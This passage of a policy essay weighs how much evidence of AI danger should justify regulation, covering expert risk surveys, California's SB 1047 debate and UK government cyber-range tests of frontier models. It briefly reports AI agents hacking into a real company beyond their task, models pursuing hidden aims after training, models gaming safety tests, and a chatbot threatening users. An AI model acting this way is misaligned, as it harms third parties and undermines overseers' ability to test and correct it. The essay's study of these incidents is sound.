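The size of the disaster then matters much less than it first seemed to. If both losses were a million instead of 1,000, a measure that added no risk would have a threshold of 0.0002%. But a measure that added a 0.1% chance of disaster would have a threshold of just over 0.2%, and no further increase in the losses would bring it below 0.2%. When both acting and not acting risk disaster, the decision depends on whether the measure removes more risk than it adds, and describing a worse catastrophe doesn't show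 whether it does.

Restrictions on AI could add risk. A ban in one country might move the research to a less careful one, or delay tools for stopping pandemics. Some economists have suggested that faster growth could be safer, because it might shorten the period when humanity is powerful enough to destroy itself but not rich enough to spend much on protection. These possibilities need evidence as much as the danger from AI does. It would be inconsistent to dismiss an AI catastrophe as speculation and then reject a rule because it might cause an equally speculative catastrophe.

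### What experts and forecasters estimate

Since 2016, the research group AI Impacts has surveyed people who publish at leading AI venues. Researchers answered the latest survey in December 2024, and the results, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, came out in September 2026. In one question, respondents estimated the chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power by the human species. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press account, the median answer was 10% and the mean 18.3%. When the survey team pooled three versions of the question, 26% of respondents gave a probability of at least 25%.

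*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the same question had a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2% in the 2023 survey. The means are higher than the medians because some people give very high answers. These surveys include loss of power as well as extinction, so the 10% is not an estimate of the chance that AI kills everyone.

In a tournament in late 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting other events, about extinction. The participants spent months trying to persuade one another, but few changed their minds. The institute has since surveyed a separate panel of experts. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the panel's estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity depended heavily on how fast AI improves.

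| Who gave the estimate | Outcome | Median | Other figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% | A quarter gave 1% or more |
| AI experts, 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 3% | Middle half from 0.25% to 12% |
| AI researchers, late 2024 | Extinction or similar loss of power, no date | 10% | Mean 18.3% |
| Expert panel, 2026, if progress is slow | AI catastrophe killing over 10% of people by 2100 | 2% | 0.08% by 2030 |
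| Expert panel, 2026, if progress is rapid | AI catastrophe killing over 10% of people by 2100 | 10% | 1% by 2030 |

In the panel's slow scenario, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks. The experts therefore disagree both about how quickly AI will improve and about what would happen afterwards.

Some people who work on AI give higher numbers. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) quotes Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at the AI company Anthropic, as putting the chance of extinction from AI within a decade above 10%. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites an estimate of about 50%, with no stated date, from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI. It also cites a report that Marcus Williams of OpenAI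 put the chance at 70% within three years if governments don't regulate and companies don't slow down together.

Estimates of catastrophic risk can also be high because catastrophe is defined much more broadly than extinction. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026) reports that a panel of 272 experts considered 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than 10% likely to cause catastrophic harm by 2030. Losses of more than $100 billion were enough to count as catastrophic, so these estimates are not comparable to estimates of the probability of human extinction.

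The surveys may also attract people who are already worried. Only about 10% of the researchers whom AI Impacts invited in 2024 responded. At a public event about AI risk at Harvard, the audience's mean estimate beforehand was 50.5% on a question adapted from the AI Impacts survey. The question was worded slightly differently, and the survey was older, but the gap between the two groups' estimates shows how much may depend on who chooses to answer.

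### Are the probabilities too unreliable to use?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue that governments shouldn't use such estimates at all. They make this case in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published on their site, AI as Normal Technology. They don't object to people making forecasts, but they think a government that restricts people's freedom must be able to justify the restriction to those who disagree.

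They consider three ways to justify a probability. An insurer can use past accidents to estimate the chance of another, but no past event is much like human extinction from AI. Astronomers can estimate the risk from a huge asteroid without having seen one strike, because they have observed thousands of small impacts and can model how size relates to frequency. Nobody has a comparable model of AI development and how people will respond to it. The third way is personal judgement, and people's judgements vary enormously. In the 2022 tournament, the 75th-percentile estimate among AI experts was at least 100 times the 25th-percentile estimate among superforecasters.

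A forecaster's excellent record is not enough reason to trust her estimates of rare disasters, because she could greatly exaggerate their probability and still have that record. Narayanan and Kapoor show this with a thought experiment. One forecaster always gives the correct probability. The other does too, except that she never goes below 1%, even for events with a one-in-a-million chance. Their scores would be so similar that it could take about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another, to establish which was better.

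They also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who think AI will transform the world are more likely to study it, and people who worry about human extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. Averaging many answers doesn't remove a bias that most respondents share, just as repeating the ulcer study Hill described wouldn't remove its bias.

This is a strong case against treating 10% as a measured accident rate. Even people who use the number sometimes admit this. In September 2026 Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of modern AI, said that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was "not an unreasonable estimate", but also that "nobody knows how to estimate it" (International Business Times, *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, 2026).

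It is less clear that a government can do without probabilities. Suppose the official must decide on the measure that costs 1 and halves the chance of losing 1,000, and that the measure adds no risk of its own. If she rejects it because nobody knows the probability of the loss, she acts as she would if she were sure that probability was below 0.2%. Leaving things as they are is also a decision, as Phillips and Goodman pointed out, and she still relies on a probability when she refuses to state one, but it is hidden.

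She doesn't need a precise number, however. When the evidence can't support a single figure, philosophers and economists can use a range, an approach called *imprecise probabilities*. Suppose the range runs from 0.4% to 10%, roughly from the superforecasters' median to the highest medians in the table. These medians come from different questions, so the range is only an illustration. A measure with a threshold of 0.2% is worthwhile at every probability in the range, while a threshold of 20% rules a measure out. The disagreement matters only for measures with thresholds within the range.

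For those, she needs a further rule. Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed in 1989 that people judge each option by the worst probabilities in its range. If the danger could be as high as 10%, doing nothing has an expected cost of up to 100. If the measure itself could add at most a 1% chance of an equal loss, acting has an expected cost of at most 61, so she should act. If it could add as much as 5%, the expected cost of acting could reach 101, so she should do nothing. The rule always gives an answer, but it relies entirely on the worst probabilities, which often have the least support.

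She could also average the estimates, as with the uncertain losses from withdrawing the nausea drug. If 0.1% and 10% seem equally likely to be right, the average is about 5%. Bates, in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, warns that averages mislead when the uncertainty covers several orders of magnitude, because the true risk is then probably well below the average. That is a good reason to report the whole range, but when a decision can't wait, the expected loss still depends on the average, even if a few high estimates account for most of that average.

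Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that work across a range of risk estimates and are "on balance helpful even if the risk is negligible". Better protection against cyberattacks would pass, since it is useful whoever the attacker is. But the second condition is very strict. Fire insurance would fail it, because the money is wasted if the house doesn't burn down. Anyone who applies this test to AI accepts only measures that would be worthwhile if there were no risk, and would reject a safeguard that cost very little against a 5% chance of catastrophe.

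Aryeh Englander, who has worked on modelling AI risk, replied to the essay that because the risk is uncertain, governments should also check whether their policies work if it is high. He also noticed that Narayanan and Kapoor say restricting AI development is likely to increase the risk of extinction. If nobody can estimate that risk well enough to justify a restriction, it is hard to see how they can know whether a restriction would raise or lower it. Their claim might be true, and they promised to argue for it in a later essay, but it needs the same kind of evidence that they ask of others.

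Their best answer, which they state openly, is that the burden of justification falls on those who want to limit people's freedom. For that reason, they examine why forecasts might be too high but not why they might be too low. Hill, who was wary of compulsion, would have sympathised. But this is a moral reason for setting a higher threshold for action. It doesn't show that the probability of catastrophe is low, and it has much less force against measures that don't compel anyone, such as paying for safety research.

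### Jones's calculations

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) starts from the value of about $10 million that regulators place on a life. At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than annual US output per person of about $85,000. He compares this with Covid-19, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of a year's output when faced with a death rate of about 0.3%, though he doesn't claim that this was the right amount.

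In Jones's main example, there is a 1% chance that AI will kill everyone, and the danger arrives once, after ten years. Unlimited spending could remove half of that risk, and spending one year's output would remove half of the removable part. The optimal spending in his model is 15.8% of output every year for the ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. If the risk starts at 0.5%, the optimal share is 8.3%, and at 0.1% it is zero. These results ignore future generations, and including one about as large as the present generation raises the 15.8% to 29.5%.

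Jones then ran ten million simulations, varying the effectiveness of spending and other inputs, with the risk spread evenly between 0% and 2%. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of output a year. It was at least 1% in about two thirds of the simulations. In 33.1% of them it was zero, mostly because the risk was very low or spending did little to reduce it. According to Gilson (2026), 1% of American output is more than $310 billion a year, and Jones thinks the right amount is "way bigger than anything we're spending now".

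The 15.8% is hard to reconcile with his own starting point, though. Ten years of spending at that rate would cost about $134,000 per person and lower the chance of death by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million a life. The model appears to include the benefit of ten years' spending but only about one year's worth of lost consumption. If costs and benefits are compared directly in dollars, the first dollar spent in this example would buy only about 40 cents' worth of safety, so the risk would have to be about 2.5%, rather than 1%, before any spending was worth its cost.

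That doesn't show that spending on AI safety is wasteful. The effectiveness figures in the example are guesses, and early spending might do much better. A programme that took 1% of output for ten years and cut a 1% risk by a tenth would cost $8,500 per person and avert an expected loss of $10,000, so it would be worthwhile even without counting future generations. But whether such a programme exists depends on what the money would achieve, and we can't learn that from a higher estimate of the danger.

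Jones also assumes that AI development goes ahead and that spending on safety creates no new dangers. His results therefore apply much more to research and protective measures than to stopping AI. In earlier work he asked whether people should accept the risk at all, and found that fairly large risks could be worth taking if AI also made people live longer.

### Back to the 8.30 train

Hill's commuter has no evidence that the world will end tonight, but he also couldn't save it by staying at home, so M, which counts only what acting would avert, is zero. Even if there were a 10% chance that the world would end, he would still need to catch the train in the other 90% of cases. We therefore can't infer from the joke how small a chance of catastrophe has to be before we may ignore it when we could do something about it.

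Hill's joke does rule out claims whose only support is that nobody can disprove them, however large the imagined disaster. If someone said that an ordinary spreadsheet program was secretly planning to kill everyone, the right response would be to keep using it. The joke applies equally to someone who opposes a modest safety rule because the rule might end civilisation in some way he can't specify.

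It doesn't rule out claims that have some evidence behind them. The Los Angeles Times reports that about 700 AI agents at OpenAI hacked into another company in the summer of 2026 while trying to solve a problem. This is far less serious than killing everyone, and it doesn't prove that AI systems will do that. But we would expect more incidents like this if AI systems were becoming hard to control, so it has a likelihood ratio above 1, unlike the mugger's threat.

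## The case for and against waiting before regulating AI

A government can accept that there is some evidence of danger from AI and still doubt that it justifies a law. California faced this question in 2024, when its legislature passed Senate Bill 1047, which covered AI models costing at least $100 million to train. According to Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024), developers would have had to publish how they prevented large-scale harm and when they would shut a model down. The bill would also have made them liable for catastrophic harm and set up a state board to oversee them.

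Supporters considered the bill modest. *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024) called it "the bare minimum" and pointed out that nobody would need a licence or a government agency's permission to train a model. Opponents included Google, Mozilla and eight Democratic members of Congress. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024.

### The case for waiting

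Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, set out much of the case against the bill in a letter of 7 August 2024 to its sponsor, the state senator Scott Wiener. She wrote that there was "little scientific evidence" of mass casualties from advanced models, while misinformation and discrimination were already harming people (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024), from a coalition led by NetChoice, a trade association of internet companies, went further and called the harms "entirely theoretical", since nobody had yet used such a model to cause mass casualties.

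These are claims about p, the probability that the hazard is real. Lofgren supported her claim by citing a study by Sayash Kapoor and others, who found too little research to tell how much danger openly released models add. That is a reason to be unsure about p, but it doesn't show that p is low.

A better argument concerns M, which counts only the loss that acting would prevent. Lofgren complained that the bill relied on tests and standards that didn't exist yet, so a developer could comply without making anyone safer. Newsom (2024) added in *SB 1047 Veto Message* that smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as the expensive ones, and that the bill could give people "a false sense of security". If half the danger came from models the bill didn't cover, the evidence threshold would be at least twice as high.

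Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, argued in *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst* (2024) that governments should depart from existing regulation only once they understand the marginal risks of AI. *Marginal risk* is the danger that AI adds to what people can already do without it. Suppose someone trying to make a biological weapon has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success using textbooks and a search engine, and a 3 in 1,000 chance using an AI model as well. The marginal risk is 2 in 1,000, and even a perfect rule about AI would not reduce the other 1 in 1,000.

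F is the harm a false alarm would do. The bill would have made a model's original developer liable when someone else misused the model. Lofgren expected developers to respond by no longer releasing models openly, which would hurt the small companies that build on them. She also thought nobody would build a product around a model that its developer had to be able to switch off. Companies might leave California or keep products out of the state, as Meta had recently done in Europe. Speakers on *How Should AI Be Regulated*, a podcast from Casado's firm, a16z, say uncertainty about regulation is already driving researchers and founders to Chinese open models.

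In *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, Wiener (2024) disagreed with Lofgren, writing that innovation and public safety were complementary. Neither could settle the matter by counting the bill's effects, because it had never been in force. Lofgren reasonably inferred from developers' incentives and one partial precedent that they would stop releasing open models. People had roughly the same kind of evidence for AI catastrophe at the time.

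Opponents of the bill also thought that waiting would do little harm and that people would learn a lot in the meantime. Lofgren cited a federal report from July 2024 that recommended monitoring open models for signs of danger but not restricting them yet. Newsom mentioned risk analyses by his own agencies and guidance that the US AI Safety Institute was preparing.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have given the fullest argument that there is time to wait before regulating AI. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that AI will take decades to spread through the economy, however capable the models are, because people and institutions change slowly. If they are right, d, the share of the loss that a year's delay makes unavoidable, is small for many harms. They also make a claim about F, that drastic measures designed for superintelligent AI would do a lot of damage if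 AI turns out to be an ordinary technology.

Slow adoption is less reassuring about deliberate attacks. An attacker can use a new model on the day it comes out, even though a hospital may take ten years to change how it works. Narayanan and Kapoor would put much more effort into defences, such as better cybersecurity, than into controlling who has the models. Whether that is enough depends on whether defenders can adopt AI as fast as attackers, and Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that institutions are slow.

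The case for waiting can persuade even someone who thinks the danger is fairly likely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 10% chance of a catastrophe costing 1,000. A rule costs 5, but because the tests are so poor it would avert only 2% of the loss, or 20. Acting now has an expected benefit of 2 and a cost of 5, so it isn't worthwhile. If better tests next year would let the same rule avert 20% of the loss, it would then be worth 0.1 × 200 × (1 − d) − 5, or 15 − 20d. Waiting is better unless at least three quarters of the loss becomes unavoidable during the year. Nobody has to learn anything new about the danger for this to work, because the improvement is in the remedy. I

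n this form Lofgren's objection is a serious one, though it depends on the tests actually getting better.

Newsom and NetChoice both opposed the bill, but Newsom's position was milder. He wrote that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur" before acting. He wanted regulation informed by "an empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems, which means evidence of where their capabilities are heading, and which people can collect before anyone is hurt.

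### The case for acting first

The most direct reply is *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), by Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell. They agree that policy needs evidence, but argue that the existing evidence is biased and that demanding too much evidence before regulating makes better evidence harder to get.

The more likely a real danger would be to produce evidence, the more reassuring it is to find none. Suppose an official thinks there is a 20% chance that a technology is hazardous, and that a harmless technology would produce no evidence of danger. Finding no evidence should lower her estimate to about 2% if a real hazard would produce public evidence 90% of the time, but only to about 17% if it would do so 20% of the time.

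Casper and colleagues give several reasons for thinking AI is closer to the second case. In February 2023 Microsoft released Bing Chat, a search assistant that sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on what went wrong. Lawyers commonly advise companies not to write down dangers they notice, since an opponent could use the document in court. Some harms are also much harder to measure than others. For example, developers can fairly easily train a model not to insult a group of people, but the model may still associate that group with worse jobs or traits.

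A good record so far can mislead people too. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine times before it broke apart on its tenth launch in 1986, and those successes made it easier for engineers to disregard warnings. If every launch had carried a 10% chance of disaster, the chance of nine successes in a row would still have been 39%.

This is a good reason not to treat silence as proof of safety, but it doesn't raise the official's figure above her initial 20%. Casper and colleagues also concentrate on biases that hide danger, but other biases exaggerate it. A company may want people to think its model is powerful enough to be dangerous, and a researcher looking for alarming behaviour is more likely to publish if he finds some.

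Their argument is stronger when it says that waiting has no value if nobody has to produce the missing evidence. They therefore favour *process regulation*, which sets rules for how developers work, such as requiring them to test their models and report the results. They think that if such rules proved to be a mistake, the main harm would be some unnecessary paperwork.

When Newsom vetoed the bill, he asked three academics to lead a study of how California should regulate AI. The resulting paper, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), argues that evidence includes forecasts, simulations and comparisons with past cases as well as harms that have already happened. It says that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do extensive harm.

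The nuclear example supports less than it seems to, because physicists could predict the effects of an explosion from a well-tested theory and measurements of how atoms split. AI has nothing comparable, and the California Report itself describes the scientific foundations of modern AI as immature. Climate change is a closer match, since energy companies' own researchers forecast global warming fairly accurately decades in advance. But those researchers also had physics to work from and could check their models against measured temperatures.

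In the California Report, Bommasani and colleagues draw a better argument from the history of the internet. Its designers built it for a small community whose members trusted one another, and researchers warned early on that it was insecure. In 1988 a student, Robert Tappan Morris, released a program that got out of his control and spread to 5% to 10% of connected machines within a day. The authorities prosecuted Morris, but the underlying weaknesses remained, and by the time businesses and the public depended on the network, they were very hard to fix.

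This weakens the case for waiting for a warning before acting. The warning was impossible to miss and did little lasting damage, yet nobody made the structural changes. But the early internet's openness brought enormous benefits, and strict security rules in the 1970s might have prevented some of them.

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) calls the choice facing governments an "evidence dilemma". Acting too early may entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm. The 2025 edition had warned that early measures might prove "ineffective or unnecessary". The risk of entrenchment is a useful addition, because a useless rule does much more harm if it stays in force for decades and keeps out a better one.

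The two dangers correspond to the two losses in the rule for when to wait, which are the unrecoverable loss from acting and the harm that delay makes unavoidable. The choice is hard only when both are large. A reporting requirement that expires after three years causes little unrecoverable loss, so a small expected harm from delay is enough to justify it.

Bengio and colleagues also report in the 2026 edition that reliable safety testing before release has become harder, because models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. This weakens the case for waiting until the tests improve. Researchers may find better methods, but the evidence could still get worse if models improve at recognising tests faster than researchers improve at designing them.

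### How much of the dispute is about principle

In 2024 Rishi Bommasani and sixteen other researchers wrote in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* that if policymakers pursue "highly committal policy", the risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard". They don't ask for strong evidence before every measure, though people often cite the paper as the main academic call for evidence before regulation. On this view, the evidence needed depends on how much a measure commits people to, much as in Hill's three grades.

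Casper and colleagues criticise that article, but they accept that limited scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone *substantive regulation*, meaning limits on what developers may build or release. They deny only that it is a reason to postpone process regulation. So they too would require more evidence for more burdensome measures.

Lofgren also wanted stronger evidence for the parts of the bill she thought more burdensome. In her letter to Wiener, she objected to the liability rules and the shutdown requirement because she judged the evidence for them insufficient. She supported the protections for whistleblowers and the plan for public computing resources for research, which she thought would impose little burden.

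People who agree on the formula can still disagree about the bill. The table uses invented numbers, and each opponent differs from the supporter in only one respect.

| View of the bill | Probability of the hazard (p) | Cost of a false alarm (F) | Cost of a missed hazard (M) | Threshold (p*) | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporter | 5% | 1 | 99 | 1% | Act |
| Opponent who thinks it would be costly | 5% | 33 | 99 | 25% | Wait |
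| Opponent who thinks it would achieve little | 5% | 1 | 9 | 10% | Wait |
| Opponent who thinks the danger is unlikely | 0.5% | 1 | 99 | 1% | Wait |

Different evidence would change each opponent's mind. The one who fears the cost might reconsider if a similar law elsewhere had not driven developers away. The one who thinks the bill would achieve little would need to see that safety tests catch real problems. Only the third opponent is mainly asking for evidence of danger, although enough of it would eventually persuade the other two. Their disagreement is easy to miss when all three say that the bill is not "evidence-based".

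Some disagreement about principle remains. Casado's condition that governments should first understand the marginal risks applies, as he words it, to light rules as well as burdensome ones. He could reply that every new rule about AI development is burdensome because people can't agree on a definition of AI. He would then be accepting that the standard of evidence should depend on how burdensome a rule is, and the argument would be about F again. Narayanan and Kapoor's view that whoever restricts people's freedom must justify doing so is a difference of principle, but it is a weak objection to a rule that only requires companies to publish information.

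Casper and colleagues fairly criticize the 2024 article as vague. Bommasani's group proposed four milestones: a classification of risks, research on marginal risk, a list of possible policies, and a blueprint matching policies to conditions. Nobody could say when any of these would be complete, and researchers had arguably done the first already. A blueprint with precise conditions would be valuable because it would commit a government in advance to acting on bad news. Without one, someone could ask for more evidence indefinitely.

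Since then, several of the people who called for evidence have worked on ways to produce it. Bommasani was a lead writer of the California Report, and Fei-Fei Li, who also signed the 2024 article, was one of the report's three leaders. They and their colleagues recommended making companies disclose more, protecting whistleblowers and letting outsiders test models. In *Science* in 2025, Bommasani, Li, Narayanan and others wrote that policy should help generate scientific evidence as well as draw on it. Bommasani, Casper and Kapoor helped write the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, and Narayanan advised on it, though contributors don't necessarily endorse everything in it. Newsom signed a narrower law on transparency a year after his veto.

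This is considerable agreement about measures that impose little burden. It doesn't extend to more burdensome ones, such as blocking a model's release, because the case for those depends much more on the probability of catastrophe.

### Counted deaths and forecast deaths

Hill's statement that incomplete science does not excuse inaction is awkward to quote in favour of early regulation, because his examples usually relied on counts of people who were already ill or dead.

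At the Welsh nickel refinery, 16 men had died of lung cancer where about one death was expected. Hill also reported 11 deaths from other cancers, against an expected 10 or 11, and 67 from all other causes, against an expected 72, so the men were not unhealthy in general. All the extra lung and nasal cancers had occurred among those who worked in the chemical processes.

This is extraordinarily strong evidence. If the work had made lung cancer ten times as common, sixteen deaths would be about a trillion times more probable than if they were due to chance alone. Allowing for errors in the records or some unnoticed difference between the workers would reduce that figure a great deal, but it would still be enormous. Hill did not need to know which substance was responsible because the deaths had established that there was a hazard.

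With AI catastrophe, by contrast, people can describe how it might happen but have only partial signs and no deaths to count. The California Report, by Bommasani and colleagues, recounts that by 2025 OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on a test, and Anthropic had added safeguards to a model because the company could not rule out that the model needed them. The report also describes models that behaved well in training and then pursued other aims. In the summer of 2026 there was an actual incident, when OpenAI's agents hacked into another company, but nobody died.

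None of this evidence is nearly as strong as Hill's evidence on the nickel workers. A model can pass a virology test without being able to help a beginner through months of laboratory work. Hill's figures also showed where to intervene, because the deaths were concentrated in one part of the refinery. A worrying test result is much less help in choosing a rule that would prevent a catastrophe, so it is weaker evidence that M is large.

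Still, Hill did not think people always had to wait for deaths. In his address, before setting out his nine viewpoints, he said that a chemical already known to be toxic is "therefore suspect on the factory floor". He added that we can sometimes work out what an environment might do to people and then look for those effects. Supporters of early AI regulation can similarly argue that a system that can find and exploit weaknesses in computer networks is suspect before anyone uses it to shut down a hospital.

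She can also argue that counting deaths works only for hazards that kill a few people at a time. The refinery's owners could learn from the first sixteen deaths and protect the remaining workers. If a single disaster killed most of humanity, the proof would come too late to protect them.

I think this reply succeeds against anyone who demands counted deaths.

 

But it doesn't strengthen the remaining evidence. We know a chemical is toxic because it has poisoned people or animals somewhere else, so even Hill's suspect substance has usually done some harm that people have counted. Reasoning from mechanisms alone has a mixed record. Hill was convinced that we can't demand a plausible mechanism, because what seems plausible depends on the knowledge of the day, and he quoted a nineteenth-century essayist who thought it absurd to blame typhus on vermin. Experts' sense of what is plausible can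 also lead them to accept a false cause.

If the partial signs are three times as probable when AI poses a catastrophic hazard as when it doesn't, they raise a prior probability of 5% to about 14%. That would be enough for a measure with a threshold of 10%, but far too low for one with a threshold of 90%. On Hill's scale, such evidence is slight or perhaps fair, and he was willing to act on either when a mistake would do little harm.

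The comparison with the refinery is much closer for some other harms from AI. Bommasani and colleagues list scams, sexual images made without consent, and privacy violations among the harms with clear evidence. They list AI-enabled biological attacks and loss of control among those for which the evidence is unclear but growing. Lofgren was right that the evidence is better for the first group. But that justifies neglecting the second only if legislators can't deal with both, and Newsom signed more than a dozen AI bills on known risks in the month he vetoed SB 1047.

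### Whether demands for proof serve industry

In 1965, the year of Hill's address, a cancer doctor told the US Congress that it should do nothing about smoking without "reasonably positive evidence". Casper and colleagues print his words beside a similar passage from members of Congress opposing SB 1047 and another from a 1990 paper against action on climate change. They black out the subjects and invite readers to guess which is which. They argue that industries have often called for more research in order to delay regulation.

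The history of tobacco regulation supports them. The California Report says that tobacco companies' own research had confirmed that smoking was harmful, but the companies paid for public statements stressing the uncertainty and supported organisations that would call for further studies. One executive wrote that "doubt is our product". When Congress finally required a warning on cigarette packets, the companies lobbied to keep it to a single mild line. S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, later said that a demand for scientific proof is "always a formula for inaction and delay".

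Hill himself demanded very strong evidence before making people give up cigarettes, so "always" goes too far. The doctor's standard of "reasonably positive evidence" was lower than Hill's. He was wrong to suggest in his testimony that the evidence had not met it, because 36 inquiries had already linked smoking with lung cancer. In 2024, by contrast, there was no comparable body of evidence about AI catastrophe for opponents of SB 1047 to deny.

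The charge also applies to academics. Casper and colleagues say that five of the seventeen people who signed the 2024 article, including a vice president at Meta and founders of several AI companies, had ties to companies that regulation might affect, and that the article did not disclose these ties. A later note said that several signatories had unlisted affiliations but did not name them. Readers should have had that information. Casado was more open about his interest. Fortune (2024) reports that he told an audience, "I'm a venture capitalist, so clearly I've got a bias", and said he should not have been driving the debate over the bill, though he was.

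A motive doesn't make an argument wrong. If Casado argues that a rule should address only the risk AI adds, anyone can check his reasoning without knowing who pays him, and the California Report recommends the same approach. Motives matter when people have to take someone's word for something. A company that would lose money under a rule will probably call the rule ruinous whether or not it is. The claim is therefore weak evidence, with a likelihood ratio close to 1, and the official should ask to see the company's accounts.

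Supporters of regulation have interests too. Researchers who study AI risks would gain funding and access from rules requiring outside tests. A large developer might welcome rules that it can easily afford and its smaller rivals can't, a complaint made on the Andreessen Horowitz podcast. If a safety organisation depends on donors who fear AI, its warnings are also weak evidence until it gives its reasons. These interests are mostly much smaller than those of companies with billions at stake. The bill's opponents also weren't all companies. Mozilla, which is run by a nonprofit, worried that a developer that had tested its model properly could still be liable after someone else modified it.

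Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, examined 2,664 public comments about AI that people and organisations sent to American federal agencies. Among comments of equal length, those from businesses supplied less evidence than others, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and law. Tran and colleagues found little support for the idea that companies use public comments alone to overwhelm regulators with technical information. Their study doesn't cover private lobbying or research funding, which the tobacco companies relied on heavily.

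People who ask for evidence are better judged by whether they will help to get it, and will say in advance what finding would change their minds, than by their motives. The tobacco companies failed both tests, because they hid the results they had. Lofgren passes at least the first, since she backed whistleblower protections and public computing for research. NetChoice does badly on the second. It complained that there are "no real-world examples" of mass casualties, and if that is its objection, only a mass-casualty attack could answer it.

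## What would count as demonstrated danger from AI

People who want governments to wait for demonstrated danger before regulating AI differ on what evidence would count. NetChoice complained that nobody could point to mass casualties, while Newsom would have accepted evidence of where AI capabilities are heading.

### Five grades of demonstration

The table lists five grades of evidence and a demand that each would help to meet.

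| Grade | Example | Demand it would help to meet |
|---|---|---|
| Capability in a test | A model breaks into a simulated network | Newsom's, if repeated tests reveal a trend |
| Capability in realistic conditions | Beginners with AI do better in a laboratory than beginners without it | Casado's, since he wanted to know the marginal risk |
| Unwanted tendency in a test | A model attacks simulated systems outside its task | That of someone who doubts models ever overstep their instructions |
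| Unauthorised action in the real world | An AI agent attacks a real company without anyone asking it to | That of someone who thinks tests are too artificial |
| Large-scale harm | An attack using AI kills many people | NetChoice's |

The first two grades concern dangerous capabilities, and the next two concern misalignment. A model that helps terrorists make a weapon may be obedient, so worrying about weapons shouldn't depend on seeing a model misbehave. A catastrophe in which people lose control of an AI system would require both a dangerous capability and misalignment.

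Requiring the last grade of evidence before acting means waiting until the catastrophe has happened. A smaller disaster might come first and serve as a warning, as the Morris worm did on the early internet, but nobody can count on that.

### Attacks on simulated networks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests frontier models, often before their release. Its staff build *cyber ranges*, simulated computer networks that an AI agent has to break into. An agent here is a model that can use software tools and work through many steps without a person guiding each one.

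One range, The Last Ones, imitates a 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI thinks would take a human about 20 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the model had also finished a second range, Cooling Tower, which no model had completed before. AISI's hardest range, Zero Energy, followed in December.

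| Range | Model | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Kimi K3 | 1 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | Every completed attempt |
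| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The result for Kimi K3 comes from NIST, the American standards agency. It is the weakest success in the table, but Kimi K3 is an open-weight model, so anyone can download it and run it without the developer's supervision.

Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of a model's success rate. If both versions of Mythos Preview had a true success rate of 45%, results at least as far apart as 3 and 6 would still occur in about a quarter of such comparisons. But a single success is enough to show that a model can do a task. GPT-6.2 Astra's twelve successes are also evidence of reliability, because a model that succeeded 78% of the time would succeed twelve times in a row only about 5% of the time.

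Zero Energy was a much harder test than the others. AISI's staff spent five months building it and did not deliberately include a route for an attacker to find. They predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it on the first try, and its median attempt took about 15 hours and cost $168. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures did not mean that well-protected networks would be safe from OpenAI's next model.

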